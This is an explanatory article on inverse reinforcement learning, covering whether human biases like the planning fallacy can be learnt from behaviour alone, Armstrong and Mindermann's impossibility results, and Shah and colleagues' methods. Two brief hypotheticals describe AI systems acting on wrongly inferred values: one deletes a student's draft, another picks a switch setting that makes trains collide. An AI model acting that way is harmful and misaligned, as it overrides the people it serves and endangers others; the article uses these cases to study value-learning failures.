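# When human biases can be learnt from observed behaviour alone

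## Goals, plans and mistakes: what a learner sees and what it must infer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone wants by watching what they do. It resembles revealed preference in economics. Most IRL methods assume that the person acts well, or nearly so. Real people have systematic biases, and a program that ignores these biases will interpret some of their mistakes as things they want. Researchers have therefore asked whether a program could also learn the biases from the same behaviour, without being told which ones to look for.

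*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, sits up late over it and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would say that the student misjudged the work, but the same behaviour also fits a student who likes writing at night and does not much mind being late. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that infers these odd preferences and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Even an observer who is sure that the student made a mistake cannot tell from the dates whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later still.

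Psychologists call this misjudgement the planning fallacy and have good evidence for it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses and asked when they would submit. On average, the students' best guess was 33.9 days, and they took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most accurate. When asked to suppose that everything went as badly as possible, they gave later dates, but more than half still missed them. Students who predicted a longer wait did generally take longer (the correlation was 0.77), but their errors were mostly in one direction, which distinguishes a bias from random error. A bias here means a systematic, repeated departure from what would best serve the person's own goals.

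### Planner and reward

To state the problem exactly, Shah and colleagues split the student's situation into parts. The *world model*, w, consists of the possible states (days left, pages written), the available actions (write, sleep, go out), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the horizon, meaning how many steps the task lasts. The *reward function*, r, gives each state and action a number for how much the person wants it. The *policy*, π, is what the person does, or how likely each action is, in every state. Between them stands the *planner*, D, the process that turns a world model and a reward function into a policy:

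π = D(w, r)

The learner sees the world model w and the policy π, and must infer both the planner D and the reward r. Biases are part of D. This includes false beliefs, because w holds the true probabilities. If the student wrongly believes that ten pages take an evening, that belief is part of D.

Each explanation of the late paper is a *planner–reward pair*. One pair combines an ordinary reward function, which values a submitted paper and a night's sleep, with a planner that underestimates how long writing takes. Another combines a flawless planner with a reward function that rewards writing at midnight. If both pairs produce the same policy, they explain the student's behaviour equally well.

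### What IRL usually assumes

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both methods and finds that both assume people choose to maximise expected reward. The assumption is good enough for practical use. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

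IRL picks D in advance and solves for r. The simplest choice of D is an optimal planner, which always takes an action with the highest expected total reward. This choice is brittle because if the student once takes a worse action by accident, the learner has to count that action as no worse than the alternatives.

The usual remedy is to assume that the person is *Boltzmann rational*, choosing better actions more often but not always:

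P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over every action a′ open in state s

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The person's choices are random at β = 0 and approach those of the optimal planner as β grows.

Suppose that six weeks before a deadline the student can either start now, which is worth 2, or wait another fortnight, which is worth 1. With β = 1 the chance of starting now is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3 it is about 95%. The learner runs the same formula backwards. For two actions it simplifies to

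Q(a₁) − Q(a₂) = (1/β) · ln( P(a₁) / P(a₂) )

so that a 73–27 split with β = 1 gives back the true difference of 1.

If the student has the planning fallacy and, over many papers, waits nine times out of ten, the formula gives ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of waiting. The learner concludes that the student strongly prefers to start late, even though starting late is the worse choice by the student's own standards. Changing β rescales the 2.2 but cannot change its sign, because a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options takes the better one more than half the time. Another hundred late starts would only make the learner more certain. The noise in the formula can account for occasional mistakes, but the learner interprets a repeated mistake as a preference.

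Nobody thinks these assumptions are literally true of people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. They add that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

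### Some biases in a form that a program can simulate

Shah and colleagues defined several biases precisely enough to simulate people who have them. Each simulated person is on a grid and, at each step, either moves one square or stays put. A move sometimes goes sideways instead of in the chosen direction, and certain squares carry a reward or a penalty.

A *myopic* planner looks only a few steps ahead, so it heads for the nearest reward and doesn't consider bigger ones further away. Shah and colleagues use it to model limited computational capacity.

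An *overconfident* planner treats the likeliest outcome of each move as likelier than it is, so it takes the short path along the edge of a penalty area. An *underconfident* planner does the reverse and takes a long detour around dangers it would probably never have met. Both are deliberate simplifications. The ways people misjudge probabilities, such as overrating events that come easily to mind, depend so heavily on context that Shah and colleagues saw no obvious way to reproduce them on a grid. The overconfident planner is probably the most similar of all these planners to the student with the late paper.

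Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is $100 now or $110 tomorrow, some of them switch to the $100. Steady discounting cannot produce this switch because it takes the same percentage off for each day of delay, so the relative value of the two rewards never changes. One common hyperbolic formula gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2, the $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28 today and the $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29, so the person plans to wait. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth only $91.67, so the person takes the $100.

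A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour depends on whether they foresee temptation. On the grid, a *naive* discounter, who does not foresee it, sets out for the large reward, passes close to a small one, gives in and stays there. A *sophisticated* discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path that avoids the small reward. A learner that assumed near-perfect planning could wrongly infer that the naive discounter likes the small reward best and that the sophisticated one dislikes it.

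### The ambiguity that remains when the planner is known

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under the stated assumptions, leave only one candidate. In IRL, the reward function is not identifiable even when the learner knows the planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

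Part of the difficulty is that behaviour alone does not reveal the scale of a person's rewards. Doubling every reward does not change the best plan. For a Boltzmann-rational person, doubling the rewards while halving β does not change any choice probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the noise level to 1 by convention.

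The other part is *potential-based shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. Along any course of action each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, at the next step, with a minus sign. Everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change is safe in general without further assumptions about the task.

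Suppose one reward function gives the student 10 points for finishing the paper and nothing for reaching a half-written draft. If Φ is 5 at the half-written draft and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9, the shaped version gives 4.5 points for reaching the draft and 5 for finishing from there, and deducts half a point for each step the student stays at the draft. Both versions value finishing in two steps at 9 and stopping halfway for good at 0. Nobody could tell from any record of the student's behaviour whether the student values a half-written draft for its own sake.

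How much ambiguity about the reward remains depends on the planner the learner assumes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an optimal policy shows which actions are best but not by how much, so many reward functions fit it. Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals more, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the corresponding result for a close relative of the Boltzmann model. When the transition probabilities, discount factor and noise level are known and rewards depend only on state and action, shaping is the only ambiguity left.

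The leftover ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and Abate show that it causes no problems if the assumed planner is right and the learnt reward is used in the environment where the program learnt it. That guarantee does not hold in a new environment.

The ambiguity between planner and reward affects what a helper should do, unlike the ambiguity from reward shaping. All the shaped versions of the student's reward function agree about which plan is best, so a helper could pick any of them and give the same advice. But if the student is making a planning mistake, the helper should get the student to start earlier, whereas if the student has an odd preference, it should leave the late nights alone. These explanations conflict even when the environment stays the same. Observed behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function either, because for every reward function there is some planner that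 would produce exactly that behaviour. Shah and colleagues start from this impossibility result. Learning biases therefore requires some assumption about the planner, for instance that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

### What counts as "data alone"

The learner sees world models and behaviour, but not rewards. It cannot ask people what they prefer, and nobody marks any action as a mistake. Kang describes the standard data set as a list of states, actions and next states, and notes that the missing rewards make the problem "inverse".

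Theorists usually go further and assume the learner knows the complete policy, so that a failure can't be blamed on too few observations. Real records are less complete, and Skalse and colleagues work out how much this matters. Someone Boltzmann rational tries every action sooner or later, so a long enough record reveals their policy in every state they can reach, whereas a record of someone optimal reveals it only in the states they visit.

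These limits exclude the evidence that made the planning fallacy convincing. Buehler and colleagues could call the theses late because they had asked each student beforehand to predict when they would finish. They also note that people who overrun their own predictions typically meet important deadlines. In a classroom survey, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day they were due. For most students, then, the mistake is missing a private forecast. A learner that observes only behaviour sees when the work began and when it was handed in, but not the forecast.

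## No assumptions at all: why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

More observation would not settle the case of the late paper. In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of the problem in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* and considered it wide open.

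The table contains the person's mistakes along with their good decisions. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the student would reproduce the student's late start on the paper. To plan better than the student, a program needs a model of the student's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano thought simple models of error were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

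Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this worry as theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their learner, like Christiano's, has the person's whole policy as input. With the world model fixed, a planner D is a function that maps each reward function r to a policy π = D(r).

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A small version of the late paper example has three states: *Early*, *Late* and *After*. In each state, the student can write or rest. There is a month left in Early and a week left in Late, and the student has written nothing yet in either. Writing in Early or Late leads to After, when the outcome is settled. Resting leads from Early to Late and from Late to After. The student makes one last choice in After, and then the task ends.

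| State | What the student does | Ordinary reward (write / rest) | Reward for following the policy (write / rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | rests | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0 / 1 |
| Late | writes | 0.3 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| After | rests | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 1 |

The ordinary reward function assigns 0.8 to a paper handed in on time, 0.3 to an overdue one and 0.1 to a rest, except in the last week, when worry spoils it. Starting early would earn 0.9 in total, but the student's actual course earns 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. A planner that predicts the same reward for a late start as for an early one explains the choice, because it predicts a total of 1.0 for resting first. This planner and the ordinary reward function form the sensible pair, which most people would recognise as a student with the planning fallacy.

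Shah and colleagues start from an impossibility result, Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann: for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner D with D(r) = π. To prove this, let D be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Any six numbers between −1 and 1 could replace the ordinary rewards in the table, and this planner would still have the student rest, write and rest. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce the policy at all can explain it, so behaviour hardly restricts the planner either.

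A learner that works with probabilities meets the same obstacle. To work out how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, it has to average over planners:

P(π | r) = Σ P(π | r, D) · P(D), with the sum running over every planner D

Behaviour does not determine P(D), the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

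This ambiguity is worse than the ones that remain when the planner is known. Watching an optimal person in enough different environments can remove all of those ambiguities except the scale of the reward, which is harmless. An unrestricted planner can work differently in every environment, so more environments help only if the learner also assumes something about how planning carries over between them.

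### How much a helper can lose

Suppose a helper has to act for the student without knowing the reward function. Its *regret* under a given reward function is the gap between the most reward it could have earned and what it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann rely here on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a machine that sees its rewards only through a channel that may distort them. The student's planner can distort the evidence about the reward function in the same way. If the planner could be anything, then for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which the helper's regret is at least half of the largest possible.

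The proof compares a reward function r with its negative, −r. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under r. A policy that earns V under r earns −V under −r, where the highest possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − V under r and V − m under −r. These regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the r with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

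For the student, M is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the total for resting twice and then writing when it no longer matters. A helper that makes the student start early has no regret under the ordinary rewards and a regret of 0.8 under their negative. Leaving the student alone earns 0.5 and has a regret of 0.4 under either reward function. A helper that considers both reward functions possible and minimises its worst-case regret can do no better than 0.4. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) generalises the bound and illustrates it with two states, only one of which gives any reward. If an agent cannot tell which state gives the reward, the best it can do in the worst case is alternate between them and lose half the reward.

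The bound does not show how likely the worst case is. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every possible distortion removes any connection between the evidence and the truth. They then assumed that only a limited number of states could mislead the machine. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little novelty in applying the bound to human planners, and advised them to emphasise their other result, about simplicity. That was good advice, because a planner that ignores rewards altogether is hard to take seriously until someone tries to state a rule that excludes it.

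### Degenerate pairs and the negated pair

The obvious rule to try is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this rule against three *degenerate pairs*, which fit the behaviour perfectly but contain no useful information about what the person wants.

The planner from the proof of Theorem 1 is the *indifferent planner*. Combined with a reward function that is zero everywhere, it describes a student who wants nothing but still rests, writes and then rests again. All plans are equally good for such a student, so a helper has no reason to prefer one over another.

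The *greedy planner* always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function in the last column of the table, which gives 1 for whatever the student does and 0 for anything else. In Early, resting earns 1 and writing earns 0, so the greedy planner rests. It writes in Late and rests in After for the same reason. This student never makes a mistake, so a helper should protect the late start.

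The remaining pair negates both the greedy planner and its reward function. For any planner D, let −D be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before using it, so that −D(r) = D(−r). The negated greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the negated reward function gives −1 for everything the student does. In Early, resting now earns −1 and writing earns 0, so this planner also rests. Under this pair, the student gets every decision wrong, and a helper should arrange the opposite of each, which includes starting the paper early but also carrying on writing when the matter is closed.

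Negation works on any pair at all. If D(r) = π, then

−D(−r) = D(−(−r)) = D(r) = π

Applying it to the sensible pair gives a student who dislikes papers, especially punctual ones, but plans so perversely that they write one anyway. The best plan under these negated rewards is to rest twice and never write the paper, which is the worst plan under the ordinary rewards.

Opposite reward functions can fit the same act even when both planners are sane, unlike the one in the negated pair, which systematically pursues what it dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a full house at poker and must call or fold. Only one hand could beat hers, and it is improbable, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want the money and have trusted the odds. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have called in order to lose because his confidence convinced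 her that he had the better hand. In this round the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and each version of Alice acts rationally on her estimate of Bob's cards. Watching her play when she already knew Bob's hand would normally show which she wanted, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who reads people in this way is already making a great many assumptions about them.

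A reward function that is wrong in only some cases can still do harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which treats Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established, describes a railway junction with four possible switch settings. An agent values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. The agent will choose that setting if it optimises hard enough.

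### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Theorems of this kind, known as *no-free-lunch theorems*, usually no longer prevent learning once the learner favours simple hypotheses. Past sunrises fit both a law that the sun rises every day and a law that makes an exception for tomorrow, but the first is shorter to write down, so the learner prefers it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this preference exact using *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program can do much better than list them.

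The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages the difference has a fixed limit, but that limit can be as large as one likes. Someone could even design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair. A theorem about simplicity therefore has to exclude rigged languages, and the paper does this by considering four conversions that start from any pair (D, r) matching the behaviour:

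1. Run D on r to get the policy, build the indifferent planner from it and attach the zero reward function.
2. Run D on r to get the policy, build the reward function for following it and attach the greedy planner.
3. Do the same as in 2 and then negate both halves.
4. Negate both halves of (D, r) directly.

A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c to the complexity of a pair. In most ordinary languages, the instructions for these conversions are short. For instance, finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

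Proposition 7 is that, in a c-reasonable language, the complexity of all three degenerate pairs is within c of that of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. This holds because the first three conversions, applied to that simplest pair, each produce one of the degenerate pairs and add at most c to the complexity. Proposition 8 is that the complexities of any pair and its negation differ by at most c. This holds because the fourth conversion turns either one into the other and also adds at most c.

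A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program length. If c were 5 bits, the prior could favour the student's true reward function over its exact opposite by at most 32 to 1, or favour the opposite by as much. No observation would change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The weak point is the size of c. Armstrong and Mindermann do not calculate it for any language, and they leave what counts as small enough to intuition. The reviewer who wanted more weight on simplicity also asked for an upper bound on a similar constant in the submitted draft, since a large constant would make the result unimpressive. But the conversions are short, and it is hard to see how c could be large in a language anybody would choose for the purpose.

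Other measures of simplicity do not make the idea work. One could count running time as well as length. This neither helps nor hurts the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower because it has to run the policy once for each possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it becomes fast again if the planner has access to the reward function's source code. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

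### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that they are below the sensible pair, which might be at the minimum itself. Armstrong has sometimes claimed more than the proof establishes, for instance in a short talk that described "humans are fully rational" as typical of the simplest explanations of human behaviour. The published paper states only as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the sensible pair is well above the minimum, and supports it with mostly qualitative arguments.

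The first argument is that human bias contains a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to reproduce such differences and also classify them as errors, state by state. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Writing down a sensible pair therefore requires many choices that the behaviour does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method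 for extracting goals from behaviour.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Human behaviour is also complex, and the shortest program for it may work by computing what the person wants and then passing that through a flawed planner. Each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair, as the shortest way of generating the policy, and would be slightly longer. A learner that looked for the shortest explanation would find the sensible pair first. The long search for a recipe is weak evidence against this possibility, because nobody has searched by listing programs in order of length.

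The best answer Armstrong and Mindermann can give is that the sensible pair determines more than the student's behaviour. It also determines how far the student falls short in every state, and for a real person that list is enormous and irregular. The list is trivial for the degenerate pairs, since the shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the negated greedy pair. A program for the sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both the behaviour and the list of errors. It will be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to get the list from the behaviour.

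This answer does not prove the conjecture, because whether such a way exists is the question at issue. It does shift the burden of proof, since nobody has found one. The conference reviewer first called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, but later found the authors' explanation of it convincing. Christiano's earlier post gives another reason for doubt. Human decisions come from many entangled processes shaped by evolution, and if the brain is optimising any one thing, it is most likely reproductive success. A short program for human behaviour may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to a person's goals, or may contain a different goal, such as reproductive success.

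Another objection is that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists also explain events with a pair, the laws and the initial conditions. That pair has degenerate rivals, such as an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that ever happens, or a complete history as the starting state with laws that do nothing. The reasoning behind Proposition 7 implies that these rivals are nearly as simple as the simplest pair.

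*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's two authors, contains a reply that applies here. It imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could tell this theory from Einstein's, so it makes no difference which one is used for predictions. Two explanations of a person can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that maximised the reward function in one would act very differently from a machine that maximised the reward function in the other.

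The reply works for prediction, but physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need the right division into laws and starting states. The analogy is closer than the example of the angels makes it seem. But physicists also assume that the same laws hold whatever the starting state, and they can set up new starting states and observe what happens. For people, the nearest equivalent is to assume that one planner operates across many tasks, as Shah and colleagues do.

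Conjecture 9 is thus plausible but open. The result about negation does not depend on it, because Proposition 8 holds wherever the sensible pair lies on the scale. Whether a pair or its negation is shorter may depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the person. If one pair were plainly the original, it would be slightly shorter, because a double negation adds a few symbols. But "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally short instructions, and a table of rewards is about as long as the same table with its signs reversed.

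### Normative assumptions

The missing information has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that cannot itself be learnt by observing behaviour. Assuming that people are Boltzmann rational is too strong, and assuming only simplicity is too weak, but they saw a large, unexplored range of assumptions in between. They hoped that a few minimal assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

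Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that speaking and writing are behaviour too, so what people say they want or regret cannot by itself separate their goals from their mistakes. A learner can predict that a politician will make a certain speech without treating its content as true, and assuming a fully rational speaker with odd goals would explain the speech just as well. To treat a statement as evidence about the speaker's goals, the learner must already assume something about when people are sincere and how well they know themselves.

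Armstrong does not know how much has to be assumed. In the optimistic case, a programmer labels a few examples ("the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias"), and the learner can use these labels to interpret all of psychology as information about goals and errors. In the pessimistic case, the categories are too entangled for a few labels to be enough. The moral preference for purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust, and some biases may resemble tastes more closely than they resemble other biases. The learner would then go wrong as soon as it moved beyond the labelled examples, however intelligent it was. When Daniel Filan suggested after Armstrong's talk that real preferences have more structure than "anything in the head that affects decisions", Armstrong agreed, and said that adding structure had so far ruled out a great many candidates, but not nearly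 enough.

Work from 2026 adds assumptions but does not overturn the theorems. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person is learning to act well, rather than acting well from the start. In one version the person's average regret shrinks towards zero with experience, and in the other their choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational planner. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function, and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Both versions make an assumption about the planner that would not cover a student who is as late with the tenth paper as with the first. Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on people who choose suboptimally, or on whether they do so because they cannot optimise or because they hold a false belief.

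Yet people distinguish one another's goals from their mistakes every day. When a friend starts a paper too late, they call it a mistake, and others often agree. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so people cannot reach these judgements from behaviour alone, or from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's mistakes must share normative assumptions that they did not learn by observation.

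## One way of planning across many tasks: the assumptions and algorithms of Shah and colleagues

Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gave a version of the impossibility argument with five planner–reward pairs that all fit the same person, one sensible pair and four alternatives. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2019 study, replied in a forum comment that people have grounds for calling something a bias because they would accept a well-designed change to themselves that removed it, and because it recurs in situations where they want very different things.

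Shah and colleagues based a test on this recurrence. A learner observes someone doing many tasks and fits one planner to all of them, with a separate reward function for each task. It then observes a new task, keeps the planner fixed, and infers a reward function that explains the new behaviour. The better the planner, the simpler that reward function should be. For example, a learner whose planner includes the planning fallacy can explain the student's next late paper by an ordinary wish to hand it in on time, while a learner that assumes the student is fully rational has to attribute another odd preference to the student.

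Shah expected only the sensible pair and its negation to pass, and suggested choosing between them by assuming that people are closer to rational than anti-rational on simple tasks.

### What a hundred tasks add

To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose the true planner takes 500 bits to write down, the student's reward function for each task takes 80 bits, and the learner has watched 100 tasks.

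| Explanation | How the learner writes the rewards | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| True planner, true rewards | one by one | 500 + 100 × 80 = 8,500 |
| Greedy planner, rewards for following the policy | one by one | 100 × 580 = 58,000 |
| Greedy planner, rewards for following the policy | all together | barely more than 8,500 |
| Negated planner, negated rewards | either way | barely more than 8,500 |

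The greedy planner's rewards depend on what the student does, and the shortest way to compute the student's behaviour is to run the true planner on the true reward function. Each greedy reward function therefore contains both and takes 580 bits. Written separately, 100 of these functions are nearly seven times as long as the true explanation. But if the learner may write all 100 as one program, that program needs only one copy of the planner, and the true explanation loses almost all of its advantage. Having many tasks therefore helps only if each reward function has to be simple by itself, and even then it doesn't rule out the negated pair.

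Armstrong and Mindermann state in their abstract that observing someone in enough environments cannot resolve the ambiguity. In the body they write only that it cannot *necessarily* do so, and this milder claim is the correct one. Their argument about simplicity concerns a single environment, but it extends to 100 tasks if we combine them into one large task that starts by assigning the student one of the 100 at random. A single reward function then covers all 100 tasks, and its program can reuse code, so the greedy pair is again close to the minimum complexity. Requiring each task's reward function to be simple by itself rules out this construction, but that requirement is an extra assumption that does not follow from a general preference for short programs.

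The indifferent planner fails for another reason. It can store all 100 policies itself in about 8,500 bits and leave every reward function at zero, the simplest one possible. But it produces the same policy for a new task whatever reward function the learner tries. Unless that policy happens to match what the student does, no reward function will fit.

The same arithmetic shows why recurrence matters. Suppose the planning fallacy accounts for 50 of the planner's 500 bits. A learner that leaves it out of the planner must add 50 bits to the reward function of every task in which the student runs late. If the student runs late in all 100 tasks, the total rises from 8,500 to 13,450 bits. If the student runs late only once, the total stays at 8,500, and the learner has no reason to call the lateness a bias.

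This reasoning also applies to tastes. Suppose 20 of the 80 bits in every reward function record that the student likes sleep. Moving them into the planner, where the learner writes them only once, reduces the total to 6,520 bits, so the learner would classify a real and steady preference as a bias. Letting the reward functions share code would remove this advantage, but the learner could then no longer rule out the greedy pair. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by generating each task's rewards at random, so the tasks had no tastes in common, whereas real people's goals overlap a great deal.

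Other researchers who combine many tasks do let the rewards share structure. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study many agents with different rewards in one environment, such as commuters on a rail network. They assume that a few common patterns, mixed in different proportions, describe everyone's choices, so no commuter has to visit every state as long as others visit the ones they miss. But Tran, Wan and colleagues also assume that every agent acts optimally apart from noise, so a mistake that all the commuters made would end up in the inferred rewards.

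Shah's test also requires separate tasks. A learner that observes all of someone's behaviour and tries to infer all of their values has only one very large task. For that case, Shah suggested assuming that people plan hierarchically, which might divide a life back into separate tasks, or that they are optimal given limited resources. Shah found both ideas unsatisfying and called them hacks.

### The three assumptions

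Shah and colleagues expressed the idea as assumptions about the demonstrator, which is their word for the person whom the learner watches:

- Assumption 1: "The demonstrator plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments."
- Assumption 2a: "The demonstrator is 'close' to optimal."
- Assumption 2b: "We know what reward function the demonstrator is optimizing for *some* tasks."

Both of their algorithms need Assumption 1, the same-planner assumption. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, because people may well use special rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. It is also insufficient, because it does not rule out the negated pair. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), a post in the series in which Shah republished Armstrong's argument, says the method assumes less than noisy optimality does, but warns that with no assumptions it would probably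 infer the negated reward function.

With Assumption 2a, the near-optimality assumption, the learner still needs only observed behaviour. This is the normative assumption that selects the sign of the reward. It does not count against the explanation in which the student never makes a mistake, because a fully rational planner satisfies it perfectly. Only the same-planner assumption, together with a demand for simple rewards, counts against that explanation.

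Assumption 2b adds supervision by requiring somebody to tell the learner what the person wants in some of the tasks. The learner can use these known-reward tasks to determine the sign directly. If it knows that the student wants to hand in papers on time, and the student mostly does, it can rule out a planner that pursues the opposite. The person does not have to plan well, since the learner could identify a terrible planner in the same way.

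Filan, who interviewed Shah about the study in 2020 for the podcast AXRP, thought that known rewards were less unrealistic than they might seem. Some economists pay participants in their experiments with lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize, because they double the chance of winning, whereas twice as much money may not be worth twice as much to that person. The method still assumes that people should judge gambles by expected value, and it stops working once someone holds all the tickets.

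### A planner that a program can adjust

Shah and colleagues represent candidate planners with a neural network, f, that takes a world model and a reward function and returns a policy. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, θ. A program learns a planner by adjusting these weights through *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each one slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This works only if the error changes smoothly, or nearly so, as the weights change. A planner with this property is called a *differentiable planner*.

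The one they chose comes from Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*. It imitates value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal policies. The method starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats two calculations:

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′), with the sum running over every next state s′

Vₙ₊₁(s) = the highest Qₙ(s, a) over all actions a

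In a corridor of four squares, suppose only the last square gives a reward, 10 for each step spent there. Moves always succeed, and γ is 0.9. After one round, the last square has a value of 10 and the others have zero. The nonzero values then spread back one square per round, so the third square has a value of 9 after two rounds, and the second has 8.1 after three.

Tamar and colleagues noticed that on a grid these calculations are the same as those of a convolutional network, the kind widely used to recognise images. Their network works as follows:

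1. It lays the rewards out as an image, with one number for each square.
2. For each action, it slides a 3×3 window of weights over the image and computes a weighted sum of every square and its neighbours. The weights play the part of discounted transition probabilities. If "go right" succeeds 80% of the time and slips up or down 10% of the time each, the window has 0.72 on the right-hand square and 0.09 on the squares above and below. The sums are the Q-values of that action.
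3. At each square, it keeps the highest Q-value of any action. This is the square's new value.
4. It stacks the values with the reward image and repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. It reads off the Q-values at the person's current square, and a last layer turns them into a probability for each action.

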